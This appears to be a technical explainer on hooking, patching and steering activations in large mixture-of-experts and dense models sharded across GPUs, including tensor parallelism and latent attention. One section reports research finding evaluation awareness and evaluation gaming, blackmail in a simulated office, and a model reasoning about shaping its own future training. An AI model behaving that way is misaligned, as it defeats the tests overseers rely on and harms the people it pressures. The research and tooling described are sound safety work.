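# Capturing and editing internal activations in mixture-of-experts models sharded across many nodes

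## What is measured inside a model, and how a large model is divided among processors

A large language model turns text into numbers and uses them to compute a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its weights are the numbers produced by training, and they stay the same for every input. Its activations are the vectors and larger arrays (tensors) that it computes while processing a particular input, so they change with every prompt. Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from these internal numbers. Much of this research involves reading an activation while the model runs, or changing one to see what happens to the output.

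Capturing and editing activations each take a few lines of code on a model that fits on a single graphics processor (GPU). The largest open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are too big for one GPU and run on many GPUs in several machines. The activation a researcher wants may then exist only in pieces, in several identical copies, in an unexpected order, or on a different machine from the researcher's code. Which of these applies depends on how the model computes and how engineers divide it.

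### The parts of a transformer layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of similar layers. For each token the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream. A layer contains an attention block and a feed-forward block. Each block reads the stream and adds its output back to it:

h ← h + Attention(norm(h))

h ← h + FeedForward(norm(h))

Here h is the residual stream for one token, and norm rescales the vector to a standard size before the block uses it. Because each block only adds to the stream, the stream after layer 20 equals the token's starting vector plus the outputs of forty blocks. This makes the stream the most common place to measure. A researcher might train a linear probe (a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the vector's entries) on the stream at one layer to estimate whether the model treats a statement as false.

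The attention block moves information between tokens through many heads that work in parallel. Each head computes a query from the current token, and a key and a value from each token up to and including the current one. It compares the query with the keys to get weights that add up to one, then uses these weights to output a weighted average of the values. A final matrix maps the outputs of all the heads back to the width of the residual stream and sums them. In "Mary thanked John because she", one head might place most of its weight on "Mary" when the model processes "she".

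The feed-forward block treats each token separately. In a dense model every token passes through the same feed-forward network, and so through all of its weights. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model replaces that single network, in most layers, with many smaller ones called experts, plus a small router that picks a few of them for each token. NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a technical report on the company's training library, gives the standard form. The router multiplies the token's vector x by a weight matrix to get one score per expert, converts the scores to probabilities, and keeps the k highest. The layer's output is then a weighted sum. With a term for the shared expert that some models add, it reads:

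y = Σ gᵢ(x) · Eᵢ(x) + S(x), with the sum running over the k selected experts

Eᵢ is the i-th expert, gᵢ is the weight the router assigns to it (the gate weight), and S is a shared expert that every token uses. Suppose a layer has four routed experts, the router gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and k is 2. The output is 0.5 times the first expert's result plus 0.3 times the second's, plus the shared expert's result. The other two experts do not run. Some models replace the softmax in NVIDIA's formula with a sigmoid function, which scores each expert independently, and some rescale the selected weights so that they add up to one. DeepSeek-V3, one of the two running examples below, does both.

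NVIDIA divides the work of an MoE layer into four stages: route, dispatch, compute and combine. The router chooses experts for each token. The dispatch stage then reorders the tokens to group them by expert and sends them to the GPUs that hold those experts. The experts process the tokens, and the combine stage brings the results back and sums them. Between dispatch and combine, the tokens are therefore out of their original order and often on another machine.

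### Hooks, patching and steering

A hook is code that a researcher attaches to a point in the model to read or replace the tensor passing through. In PyTorch, the programming library behind most open-weight models, a hook on layer 30 runs each time layer 30 finishes. It receives the layer's output and can save it or return a different tensor for the rest of the model to use. The hook receives only the tensor held by its local process, and PyTorch does not warn the researcher if that is only part of the full tensor.

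Activation patching copies an activation from one run, the donor, into another, the receiver. For example, the donor prompt might be "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and the receiver prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of". The researcher saves the donor's residual stream at layer 20 for the last token of "Eiffel Tower", then runs the receiver prompt and, during that run, overwrites the residual stream at layer 20 for the last token of "Colosseum" with the saved vector. If the model's answer shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", the copied vector carried information about which landmark the sentence concerns. Repeating the test for every layer and token maps where that information is, but requires many runs.

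Steering replaces an activation h with h + αv, where the vector v is a direction and α sets the strength. In an MoE model, a researcher can also steer by raising or lowering the router's scores for particular experts. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*, a 2026 conference paper, applies the vector method to a model trained to behave differently when it detects a test. Adding the vector suppressed the model's awareness of the test, and the model then acted as it would with real users.

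In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) applied such an intervention to a fine-tuned version of Qwen3.5-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. Their most effective direction came from the difference between average activations on prompts that describe an evaluation and on prompts that describe real use. They added it at six layers, spaced four apart. To push the model towards treating a prompt as an evaluation, they used layers 8 to 28 and a vector 10% as long as the residual stream at each layer. To push it the other way, they used layers 20 to 40 and a vector 12% as long. This kind of intervention has to reach several layers in a single run, with the right strength at each, and on a divided model those layers may be on different machines.

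### Why researchers want the largest models

Smaller models are far easier to work with, but they do not always show the behaviours that matter for safety, which is the main reason to study very large ones. In early 2026 Read and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, reported evaluation awareness in Kimi K2.5, a model of about a trillion parameters from Moonshot AI, and evaluation gaming in GLM-5, a 744-billion-parameter model from Z.ai. They did not find these behaviours in the smaller models they tested. Evaluation awareness means that the model recognises a test as a test. Evaluation gaming means that the model also behaves differently because of that recognition, which makes the test's result a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. The distinction matters for Kimi K2.5, which resorted to blackmail in a simulated office about as often when it voiced suspicion of a test as when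 it did not.

The part of that finding about awareness now needs a qualification. Donnelly and colleagues ran the unmodified Qwen3.5-27B on Agentic Misalignment, the set of tests that includes the blackmail scenario, and it voiced the thought that it was being evaluated in 13.5% of its responses. The rate for Kimi K2.5 was about a quarter, but the two teams used different procedures, so the gap means little. A model that fits on one or two GPUs can evidently recognise a test. The case for studying the largest models rests more on gaming, and on behaviours such as the one described in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026). While reviewing transcripts of ordinary tests at the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, Højmark and Newman noticed that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how its present actions might shape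 later training. A model would need to reason this way to feign good behaviour during training. In their examples, though, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it took to be its developer's own. They report no comparison across model sizes.

Activations are also worth examining when a model's written reasoning is available, because that reasoning may omit relevant information. Donnelly and colleagues cite tests by the UK AI Security Institute on two versions of Anthropic's Claude. When asked after an interaction whether it had been an evaluation, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of evaluations and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. The share of interactions in which the model mentioned the matter unasked fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Open mentions can therefore become less frequent as awareness rises, and internal measurements might separate the two.

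So far these methods do this poorly. Donnelly and colleagues trained their Qwen model to print a particular symbol in its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the symbol from earlier activations. Ten linear probes and two newer families of methods did not consistently beat chance. The result is only weak evidence of how the methods would perform on a trillion-parameter model, because the team tested one fine-tuned model of modest size and built the methods on the original model before applying them to the fine-tuned one. It does suggest that methods need testing on the models where the behaviour occurs.

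### How large the models are

Two models serve as running examples. DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a mixture-of-experts model, and several later models follow its design closely. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is dense. It has no router or experts, so it is a simpler example of how engineers split a model by matrix and by layer.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
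|---|---|---|
| Type | mixture of experts | dense |
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 405 billion |
| Parameters used per token | 37 billion | 405 billion |
| Layers | 61, of which 58 are MoE | 126 |
| Width of the residual stream | 7,168 | 16,384 |
| Query heads per layer | 128 | 128 |
| Keys and values | one compressed vector per token, expanded for all heads | 8 key-value heads, each serving 16 query heads |
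| Routed experts per MoE layer | 256, of which each token uses 8 | none |
| Shared experts per MoE layer | 1 | none |

DeepSeek-V3's main model has 671 billion parameters. NVIDIA's figure of 685 billion is the size of the published download, which also includes a 14-billion-parameter module that predicts tokens beyond the next one.

The experts account for almost all of DeepSeek-V3's parameters. Each expert consists of three matrices of 7,168 by 2,048 numbers, or about 44 million parameters. With 256 experts in each of 58 layers, the total is 654 billion, about 97% of the model. Everything else, including all the attention blocks, has about 17 billion.

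Such models need more than one machine for their weights alone. A common server for this work holds eight Nvidia H100 GPUs with 80 gigabytes (GB) of memory each, or 640 GB in all. Meta published Llama 3.1 405B with two bytes per parameter, so its weights take 810 GB. DeepSeek-V3 uses one byte for most of its parameters and needs about 671 GB, which is still slightly more than the server has. Both models also need memory for activations and for the keys and values they store for earlier tokens.

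The limit depends on the hardware and on numerical precision. Eight H200 GPUs, with 141 GB each, hold either model. Meta also offers Llama 3.1 405B at one byte per parameter, which fits on the H100 machine, though rounding the weights slightly changes the activations being studied. Many supercomputers have only four GPUs in each machine, so the same model takes up more machines.

Newer models have grown faster than this relief. The table gives figures for some of the largest open-weight models of 2026, all mixtures of experts. The figures come from *Model Architectures*, a catalogue by SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm that benchmarks these models.

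| Model | Maker | First released | Total parameters | Used per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | January 2026 | 1.0 trillion | 32 billion |
| Muse Spark 1.3/Open | Meta | October 2026 | 816 billion | 42 billion |
| GLM-5 | Z.ai | February 2026 | 744 billion | 40 billion |

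The Hugging Face article *GLM-5* gives the same size for that model, about double the 355 billion parameters of its predecessor, GLM-4.5. Kimi K3 would need 1.4 TB even at half a byte per parameter, more than eight H200s can hold. Moonshot designed Kimi K2.5 for half-byte weights, so its trillion parameters take more than 500 GB and barely fit on eight H100s.

The SemiAnalysis catalogue also lists "gated residuals" among the features of Muse Spark 1.3/Open, a departure from the plain addition described above. A researcher who reuses code from another model on one like this should check how the new model is implemented before treating the residual stream as a simple sum of block outputs.

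### Four ways to divide a model

Each process in a distributed run has a number, called its rank, and usually controls one GPU. Engineers divide the work among ranks in four main ways, and large deployments combine them.

**Tensor parallelism** splits each weight matrix across ranks. With eight ranks, each holds an eighth of every matrix in Llama 3.1 405B, including 16 query heads and one key-value head per layer. Each rank uses its slice to compute a partial result. The ranks then perform an all-reduce, a communication step that adds up the partial results and gives every rank the total. In the standard arrangement this happens twice per layer, once after attention and once after the feed-forward block, so the ranks need fast links between them.

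**Pipeline parallelism** places consecutive groups of layers on different ranks. Each group passes the residual stream to the next. Communication happens only at the boundaries between groups, which suits the slower links between machines. The groups can differ in size, which is useful for a model like DeepSeek-V3, whose 61 layers do not divide evenly.

**Expert parallelism** places whole experts on different ranks and sends tokens to them. Tensor parallelism could instead split each expert across ranks, but the experts are already small. Splitting DeepSeek-V3's experts across eight ranks would reduce the inner width on each rank from 2,048 to 256, and NVIDIA points out that such small computations use a GPU inefficiently. Expert parallelism avoids this but adds dispatch and combine traffic in every MoE layer. NVIDIA found that, when training models like DeepSeek-V3 with experts spread over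 several machines, this traffic can take up to 60% of the total time without optimisation.

**Data parallelism** runs several copies of a model, or of part of one, and gives each copy different inputs. For example, two copies of Llama 3.1 405B can each process half of a set of prompts. This raises the number of prompts a cluster can handle at once, but it doesn't help a model fit in memory. Because the prompts are split between copies, a donor prompt and its receiver can end up on different ones.

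*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) lists two further kinds, sequence and context parallelism. Both divide the tokens of a long input among ranks, so a single prompt's activations may be spread across several ranks.

For a model too large for one machine, vLLM's *Parallelism and Scaling*, a guide to a widely used open-source program for running language models, recommends tensor parallelism within each machine and pipeline parallelism between machines. For MoE models it describes a mixed scheme, with data parallelism for the attention blocks and expert or tensor parallelism for the experts. On two machines with eight GPUs each, the running examples could then look like this:

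```
Llama 3.1 405B: tensor parallelism 8, pipeline parallelism 2

  Machine A, GPUs 0-7     layers 1-63, an eighth of every matrix per GPU
        |
        |  residual stream crosses once
        v
  Machine B, GPUs 8-15    layers 64-126, an eighth of every matrix per GPU


DeepSeek-V3: data-parallel attention, expert parallelism 16

  Every GPU, 0-15         attention blocks of all 61 layers, for its own prompts
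        |  ^
        v  |  tokens travel to their experts and back, in each MoE layer
  Every GPU, 0-15         16 of the 256 routed experts in each MoE layer
```

The Llama arrangement puts about 51 GB of weights on each GPU. The DeepSeek arrangement puts about 58 GB on each, made up of 41 GB of experts and a full copy of the model's other weights, which take up 17 GB.

The same hook receives different data in the two arrangements in the diagram. On GPU 3 in the Llama arrangement, a hook on the attention heads of layer 10 receives data from 16 of the 128 heads, and a hook on layer 100 never runs because that layer is on the other machine. In the DeepSeek arrangement, GPU 3 has every head of layer 10, but only for the prompts assigned to it. A hook on one of its experts receives only the tokens that the router sent to that expert. These tokens come from prompts across the cluster and arrive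 grouped by expert.

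## Reading and changing the residual stream and attention heads under tensor parallelism

Under tensor parallelism, a hook on one GPU receives a complete copy of a tensor, a slice of it, or a partial sum, depending on the hook's place in the layer. A complete copy has the same values on every rank. A slice contains only some of the entries, and other ranks hold the rest. A partial sum has the full shape but contains only one rank's contribution to the total. The correct way to read or edit the tensor depends on which of these the hook receives.

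### One layer, step by step

Most tensor-parallel software follows the scheme that Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues (2019), in *Megatron-LM*, introduced for training. vLLM adapted it for running finished models. The feed-forward block is the easiest place to start. In its simplest form it computes

Z = f(XA)B

where X holds the normalised residual stream of all tokens, A widens it, f is a nonlinear function that acts on each number separately, and B brings the result back to the stream's width. With two ranks, the scheme cuts A by columns and B by rows. Each rank r then computes

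Yᵣ = f(XAᵣ)  (a slice of the inner activations)

Zᵣ = YᵣBᵣ  (a partial sum)

and an all-reduce gives both ranks Z = Z₁ + Z₂.

Cutting A by columns lets each rank apply f to its own numbers without waiting for the other. If A were cut by rows instead, each rank would have only a partial sum before f, and applying f to each partial sum before adding them can give a different result from applying f to the total. For example, if f replaces negative numbers with zero and the partial sums are 3 and −2, the correct result is f(1) = 1, but applying f on each rank first gives 3 + 0 = 3. The ranks would need an extra round of communication to avoid this.

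The scheme splits attention in the same way. It cuts the query, key and value matrices by columns, so each rank computes whole heads locally. It cuts the output projection, the attention block's final matrix, by rows, and an all-reduce then sums the ranks' partial outputs. Every rank keeps a complete copy of the residual stream and repeats the norms and residual additions on it, because this is faster than computing them once and sending the result.

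The table applies this to Llama 3.1 405B on eight ranks, for T tokens. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, gives the feed-forward block's inner width as 53,248. The model has 128 attention heads, each 128 numbers wide.

| Point in the layer | Shape on each rank | What a hook receives |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream entering the layer | T × 16,384 | complete copy |
| Output of the norm | T × 16,384 | complete copy |
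| Queries | T × 2,048 | slice (16 heads) |
| Keys and values | T × 128 each | slice (1 key-value head) |
| Head outputs, before the output projection | T × 2,048 | slice (16 heads) |
| Output projection, before the all-reduce | T × 16,384 | partial sum |
| Attention output, after the all-reduce | T × 16,384 | complete copy |
| Inner feed-forward activations | T × 6,656 | slice |
| Feed-forward output, before the all-reduce | T × 16,384 | partial sum |
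| Feed-forward output, after the all-reduce | T × 16,384 | complete copy |

Checking the shape will catch a slice. It will not catch a partial sum, which is exactly as large as the complete tensor.

Whether a hook falls before or after the all-reduce depends on the software. In vLLM, the class for row-split matrices performs the all-reduce inside its forward function, so a PyTorch hook on the output of the output projection receives a complete copy, while a hook on its input receives a slice of the head outputs. The same class has a setting that skips the all-reduce and returns the partial sum. vLLM also has a module, written for the norm in Google's Gemma models, that merges the all-reduce with the norm that follows it. In a model that uses this module, a hook on the output of the attention block would receive a partial sum instead of a complete copy. Running one prompt and comparing the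 tensor across ranks is a useful check before relying on any hook. Identical values mean a complete copy, and different values in a full-sized tensor usually mean a partial sum.

### Adding a vector before and after the all-reduce

Suppose a researcher wants to add a steering vector v to the output of an attention block, and the same hook runs on all eight ranks. If the hook runs before the all-reduce, each rank adds v to its partial sum pᵣ, and the all-reduce adds up all eight copies:

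Σ (pᵣ + v) = Σ pᵣ + 8v

If the eight partial sums for one entry of the vector are 0.3, −0.1, 0.2, 0.0, 0.4, −0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, they add up to 1.0. Adding the corresponding entry of v, 0.5, should give 1.5 on every rank.

| Where the hook adds 0.5 | Result on rank 0 | Result on ranks 1–7 |
|---|---|---|
| After the all-reduce, on every rank | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Before the all-reduce, on one rank | 1.5 | 1.5 |
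| Before the all-reduce, on every rank | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| After the all-reduce, on rank 0 only | 1.5 | 1.0 |

vLLM avoids the same mistake with the model's own biases, which are fixed vectors that some projections add to their results. For row-split matrices, it adds the bias on rank 0 only so that the bias isn't added more than once, according to a comment in the code. It also stops with an error if a developer turns off the all-reduce for a layer with a bias. It has no such protection for a vector that a researcher's hook adds.

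The effect of adding a steering vector at eight times its intended strength can easily be mistaken for a finding about the model. This error would have raised the steering vectors of Donnelly and colleagues from 10–12% of the residual stream's norm to 80–96%. Even a fourfold difference had a large effect in *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026), which shortens a model's written reasoning by adding a vector at paragraph breaks. When Vitenko reversed the vector on Qwen3-1.7B, outputs became 35% longer at a quarter of the stream's norm and 230% longer at the full norm. At the full norm, more than half of the outputs also reached the token limit, and accuracy fell by 5 percentage points.

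Adding v on one rank after the all-reduce causes a less obvious error. Rank 0 holds h + v and the other seven hold h. In the next block, rank 0 computes its share of the heads from the steered stream, while the others compute theirs from the unsteered one. The all-reduce sums these results and gives every rank the same total, a. The streams become h + v + a on rank 0 and h + a elsewhere, so they still differ by v, as they do after every later block. The scheme of Shoeybi and colleagues splits the final projection by vocabulary, so rank 0 scores an eighth of the possible next tokens from a steered stream and the other ranks score the rest from an unsteered one. No steering strength would produce this mixture of scores on a single GPU, and the program reports no error.

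For the residual stream, then, capture needs one rank and steering needs all of them. Reading all eight copies would only multiply the data by eight. An edit that uses random numbers, such as adding noise, needs the same random seed on every rank, or the copies will drift apart. The rule differs for slices and partial sums:

| The hook receives | To capture | To add a vector v |
|---|---|---|
| Complete copy | read any one rank | add v on every rank |
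| Slice | read the ranks that hold the wanted part and join their slices | each rank adds its own part of v |
| Partial sum | sum over all ranks | add v on exactly one rank |

Halving the partial sum on every rank is correct, because the halved partial sums add up to half the total. Overwriting the partial sums with a donor activation works only if one rank writes the donor vector and the others write zeros. An edit that depends on the vector's norm, or that applies only when a probe's score passes a threshold, needs the complete tensor. Moving the hook after the all-reduce is usually simplest.

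### The two tensors that make up the stream in vLLM

In vLLM, a hook on a whole layer does not receive the residual stream as one tensor. The code for a Llama layer in vLLM returns two tensors, named `hidden_states` and `residual`. The first is the output of the layer's feed-forward block. The second is the stream as it stood after attention, without that output. vLLM adds them together at the start of the next layer, inside the norm:

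s = hidden_states + residual

residual ← s

hidden_states ← norm(s)

Doing the addition and the norm together saves a pass through GPU memory. It also means the stream after layer 20 does not exist as a single tensor until layer 21 begins.

Vitenko ran VERS inside vLLM, and its hook edits the sum of the two tensors. It has to, because VERS sets the strength of the steering relative to the length of the stream:

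h ← h + α‖h‖N

Here N is a unit vector and ‖h‖ is the norm of the full residual stream. Computing ‖h‖ from `hidden_states` alone would scale the vector to the norm of the last feed-forward output, which can be very different.

Simpler edits also go wrong if they ignore one of the tensors. Suppose one entry is 5.0 in `residual` and 1.0 in `hidden_states`, so the stream is 6.0, and a researcher wants to patch in a donor value of 4.0. Overwriting `hidden_states` with 4.0 makes the stream 4.0 + 5.0 = 9.0. The correct patch either writes 4.0 to one tensor and zero to the other, or writes 4.0 − 5.0 = −1.0 to `hidden_states`. A fixed vector can be added to either tensor, but adding it to both doubles the change. A probe trained on the full stream in another library will give meaningless scores if it reads only `hidden_states`.

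In the standard arrangement, each rank holds a complete copy of both tensors, so the edit still has to run on every rank. Vitenko used the method on models up to Qwen3-235B-A22B, a mixture-of-experts model with 235 billion parameters. In MoE layers, the hook acts after the model has combined the expert outputs.

### When the ranks split the stream by token

A rank may hold the residual stream for only some of the tokens. Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, pointed out that ordinary tensor parallelism wastes memory between the blocks, where every rank stores the same tensors. By their count for training, these tensors take up 10 bytes per layer on each rank for every token and every unit of the stream's width, however many ranks there are. Because the norms and additions treat each token separately, each rank can instead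 handle only some of the tokens, which they called sequence parallelism.

It replaces the all-reduce with two other communication steps. An all-gather joins the ranks' slices and gives every rank the whole tensor. A reduce-scatter adds up a tensor over ranks, like an all-reduce, but gives each rank only its own part of the total. If Xᵣ is the stream for the tokens on rank r, a feed-forward block becomes:

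Yᵣ = norm(Xᵣ)  (rank r's tokens only)

Y = all-gather(Y₁, Y₂, …)  (all tokens, on every rank)

Wᵣ = f(YAᵣ)Bᵣ  (a partial sum for all tokens)

Xᵣ ← Xᵣ + reduce-scatter(W₁, W₂, …)  (rank r's tokens only)

An all-reduce usually consists of a reduce-scatter followed by an all-gather, so this arrangement sends no more data than before. Hooks inside the blocks are unaffected, but between the blocks each device now holds the residual stream for only a slice of the tokens.

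Suppose a prompt of 4,096 tokens is split across eight ranks, with 512 consecutive tokens on each. If tokens, ranks and positions are numbered from zero, token 1,000 is at local position 488 on rank 1. Capturing the stream for the whole prompt requires reading all eight ranks and joining the results in token order. Code that saves only rank 0 returns just the first 512 tokens, but each has its full width of 16,384, so checking the width won't reveal the error. To steer every token, each rank adds v to its own rows, and no token receives it twice. To steer only token 100, only rank 0 should add v. A hook that edits local position 100 on every rank would also change tokens 612, 1,124 and five others.

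Training libraries commonly use this arrangement. *Tensor parallelism*, a documentation page for the Kempner Institute's training library KempnerForge, describes output projections that end in a reduce-scatter and norms that run on a token-split stream. The arrangement also occurs during inference. AWS's documentation for its Trainium 2 and 3 chips shows an MoE layer in which each of eight ranks starts with an eighth of the prompt's tokens.

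### Gathering, editing and splitting again

Some edits depend on entries that several ranks hold. Removing a direction u from the inner feed-forward activations y is an example:

y ← y − (y·u)u

In Llama 3.1 405B, the dot product y·u runs over all 53,248 entries, and each of eight ranks holds 6,656 of them. The general solution is to gather the whole tensor, edit it and split it again:

```
full  = all_gather(local)       # T x 6,656 per rank  ->  T x 53,248 on every rank
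full  = edit(full)              # the same edit on every rank
local = full[:, start:end]      # each rank keeps its own 6,656 columns
```

Every rank has to take part in the all-gather. If only rank 0 has the hook, rank 0 will wait for data the other ranks never send, and the run will hang.

Many edits do not need the whole tensor. To add a vector, each rank can add its own slice of the vector, with no communication. To remove a direction, each rank can compute its part of the dot product and an all-reduce can sum the eight parts, so the ranks exchange one number per token instead of 53,248.

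vLLM merges the query, key and value projections into one matrix for speed, so joining the ranks' output slices end to end puts the columns in the wrong order. For Llama 3.1 405B on eight ranks, each rank's output has 2,304 columns: 2,048 for its queries, then 128 for its keys and 128 for its values. Joining the eight outputs end to end gives the queries, keys and values of rank 0, then those of rank 1, and so on, so the first 16,384 columns contain a mixture of all three instead of just the queries. The three parts need to be separated on each rank before each part is joined across ranks. The same problem arises in the feed-forward block, where vLLM also merges the two widening matrices whose outputs Llama multiplies together.

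PyTorch's distributed tensor type, DTensor, has a label called a placement that records what each device holds. *Distributed inference*, a guide to Hugging Face's Transformers library, lists the possible values: Replicate for a complete copy, Shard for a slice and Partial for a sum still waiting for its reduction. A hook that receives a DTensor can call `redistribute` to get the complete tensor, edit it and convert it back. In practice, the label is often missing. PyTorch's column-split layers return an ordinary tensor containing the local slice by default, and several strategies in Hugging Face's guide avoid DTensor because it does not support some operations.

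### Which rank holds which head

Papers and configuration files number a model's heads from 0 to 127, but each rank numbers its own heads from zero. With N ranks, each rank of Llama 3.1 405B holds 128/N query heads, and the conversion is

rank = ⌊head ÷ (128/N)⌋

local number = head mod (128/N)

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Sixteen consecutive query heads share each key-value head, so the key-value head for a query head is ⌊head ÷ 16⌋. This gives, for a few heads:

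| Query head | Key-value head | Eight ranks: rank, local number | Sixteen ranks: rank, local number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 0, 8 | 1, 0 |
| 17 | 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 1 |
| 70 | 4 | 4, 6 | 8, 6 |
| 127 | 7 | 7, 15 | 15, 7 |

With sixteen ranks, there are fewer key-value heads than ranks, so vLLM copies each key-value head to two ranks. Rank r receives key-value head ⌊r ÷ 2⌋. For example, ranks 8 and 9 both hold key-value head 4, and each has half of the query heads that use it.

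The copies of each key head have to stay identical, so a patch has to run on both ranks that hold them. Patching the keys of head 4 on rank 8 alone changes the input to query heads 64 to 71 but leaves heads 72 to 79 with the original keys. During capture, joining the keys from all sixteen ranks gives sixteen heads, eight of which are duplicates.

Newer models can need more copies of each key-value head. SemiAnalysis' *KV head replication* gives the example of Qwen3.5, which has 32 query heads and two key-value heads. When the model is split across eight GPUs, four GPUs need each key-value head. Copying the keys and values uses more memory but avoids sending them between GPUs.

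### One head's contribution to the stream

Researchers often want to know what one head adds to the residual stream, or what happens without it. If oᵢ is the output of head i and Wᵢ is the block of the output projection that belongs to it, the attention block adds

o₀W₀ + o₁W₁ + … + o₁₂₇W₁₂₇

to the stream. The projection computes this sum in one step. On eight ranks, the result on rank 4 before the all-reduce is the sum for heads 64 to 79, and after the all-reduce it is the sum for all 128. Neither can be taken apart again. Setting rank 4's partial sum to zero would remove 16 heads at once.

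The heads are still separate at the input to the output projection. On rank 4, this input is a tensor with 2,048 columns, and head 70 (local number 6) occupies columns 768 to 895. The scheme splits the output projection matrix by rows, so head 70's block is on the same rank, and a hook can compute o₇₀W₇₀ without communication between ranks.

To remove head 70, the hook sets those 128 columns to zero on rank 4 and does nothing on the other ranks. The all-reduce then passes the change on to every rank. To patch the head, the hook writes the donor's 128 columns in the same place. The residual stream rule of making the same edit on every rank does not apply here, because overwriting columns 768 to 895 on all eight ranks would change eight heads: 6, 22, 38, 54, 70, 86, 102 and 118.

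### What changes with DeepSeek's latent attention

DeepSeek-V3 stores attention data in a different form, called multi-head latent attention. It stores 576 numbers per token in each layer, whereas an ordinary model with the same 128 heads, each 128 numbers wide, would store 32,768 for keys and values. *NVFP4-MLA* (2026) describes the 576 numbers as a compressed vector of 512, called the latent, and a key of 64 that encodes the token's position. All heads share the latent and this key.

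Each head has its own matrices for expanding the latent. If cₜ is the latent for token t, head i's key is Kᵢcₜ and its value is Vᵢcₜ. The head compares its query with the key, and a second part of the query, rᵢ, with the shared position key kₜ. Before scaling, the score is

qᵢ·(Kᵢcₜ) + rᵢ·kₜ

The code comments in vLLM's *mla attention* module give two ways to calculate this. One expands the latents into separate keys and values for every head and then runs ordinary attention. A hook can read and edit those keys and values as it would in Llama. The other, which vLLM uses when generating new tokens, moves the expansion to the query:

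qᵢ·(Kᵢcₜ) = (Kᵢᵀqᵢ)·cₜ

The head can then compare its converted query directly with the stored latents. It averages the latents using the attention weights wₜ, and applies Vᵢ once at the end:

Σ wₜ(Vᵢcₜ) = Vᵢ(Σ wₜcₜ)

The results are the same apart from rounding, but in this form no tensor holds the keys or values of an individual head. A hook that reads them could therefore work on the prompt but have nothing to read once the model starts generating its answer.

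In vLLM's *deepseek v2* module, whose attention code DeepSeek-V3 shares, tensor parallelism splits the matrix that produces the queries by column, so each rank computes queries for only some of the heads. Every rank has the whole matrix that produces the latent, so each computes a complete copy of the latent. *Multi-Head Low-Rank Attention* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a flaw, because each GPU has to load the full store of latents for every new token, and proposes a design whose latent can be split four ways. In a model built that way, each rank would hold only a slice of the latent, and the hooks would need to change to handle it.

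In DeepSeek-V3, a researcher can capture the latent from one rank but has to edit it on all of them. Editing the latent changes the keys and values of all 128 heads, so it cannot test a single head. It is better to do that by editing the head's output just before the output projection, where the heads are still separate. Some software may not compute this output. *TPLA* (2025) describes folding Vᵢ into the output projection, which leaves each head with a 512-number average of latents instead of its usual 128-number output. The average is still specific to one head, but a vector saved from the usual output is the wrong size to replace it.

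This head-to-rank conversion is unnecessary in the DeepSeek arrangement from the previous section, because attention there is data-parallel and every rank has all the heads.

### Attention weights that never reach memory

The attention weights, often called attention scores, are the hardest of these activations to capture because fast software never stores them. For a prompt of 16,384 tokens, one head has 16,384² weights, or 268 million, which take up 537 MB at two bytes each. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so storing all its attention weights for that prompt would take 550 GB.

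FlashAttention, the standard method in vLLM, avoids this by working through the keys in blocks small enough for the GPU's fast on-chip memory. For each query it keeps only the largest score so far (m), a running total (ℓ) and a running output (o). When it reaches a new block with scores sᵢ and values vᵢ, it finds the new maximum m′ and updates the other two:

ℓ ← e^(m−m′) ℓ + Σ e^(sᵢ−m′)

o ← e^(m−m′) o + Σ e^(sᵢ−m′) vᵢ

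After the last block, o/ℓ is the head's exact output. A key's final weight depends on the final ℓ, which is known only after FlashAttention has discarded the key's score.

One solution is to save the queries and keys, then calculate the attention weights in an analysis step after the run. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM plug-in that does this for vLLM. The researcher lists the wanted heads by layer and number, and the plug-in works out which part of the model each rank holds. The queries and keys take up much less space than the attention weights would, at 8.4 MB for one head of Llama 3.1 8B and 16,384 tokens. Often a single query is enough. In an example for detecting prompt injection (instructions hidden in a model's input), the plug-in saves only the last token's query and uses 41 selected heads to measure how much attention the original instructions receive.

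Llama rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position, so the saved tensors must be the rotated versions to give the correct attention weights. With latent attention, the tensors to save are the converted queries, the position parts and the latents, which every head shares.

*ORIGAMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026), a system for running interpretability code inside vLLM, extracts attention weights during the attention calculation. Its FlashInspect kernel, a modified version of FlashAttention, exports only weights at or above a threshold τ. As it processes each block of keys, it keeps those whose share of the running softmax total is at least τ. Each key's share can only shrink as the total grows, so a key that falls below τ can't qualify later. Once the final total is known, a second step calculates the exact weights of the remaining keys and drops any below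 τ.

Suppose τ is 0.25 and five keys have exponentiated scores of 4 and 1 in the first block, 3 and 2 in the second, and 10 in the third. After the first block, the running total is 5 and the shares are 0.8 and 0.2, so FlashInspect keeps the first key. After the second block, the total is 10, and it keeps the third key, with a share of 0.3. After the last block, the total is 20, and it keeps the fifth key, with a share of 0.5. The final weights of these three keys are 0.2, 0.15 and 0.5, so only the fifth remains.

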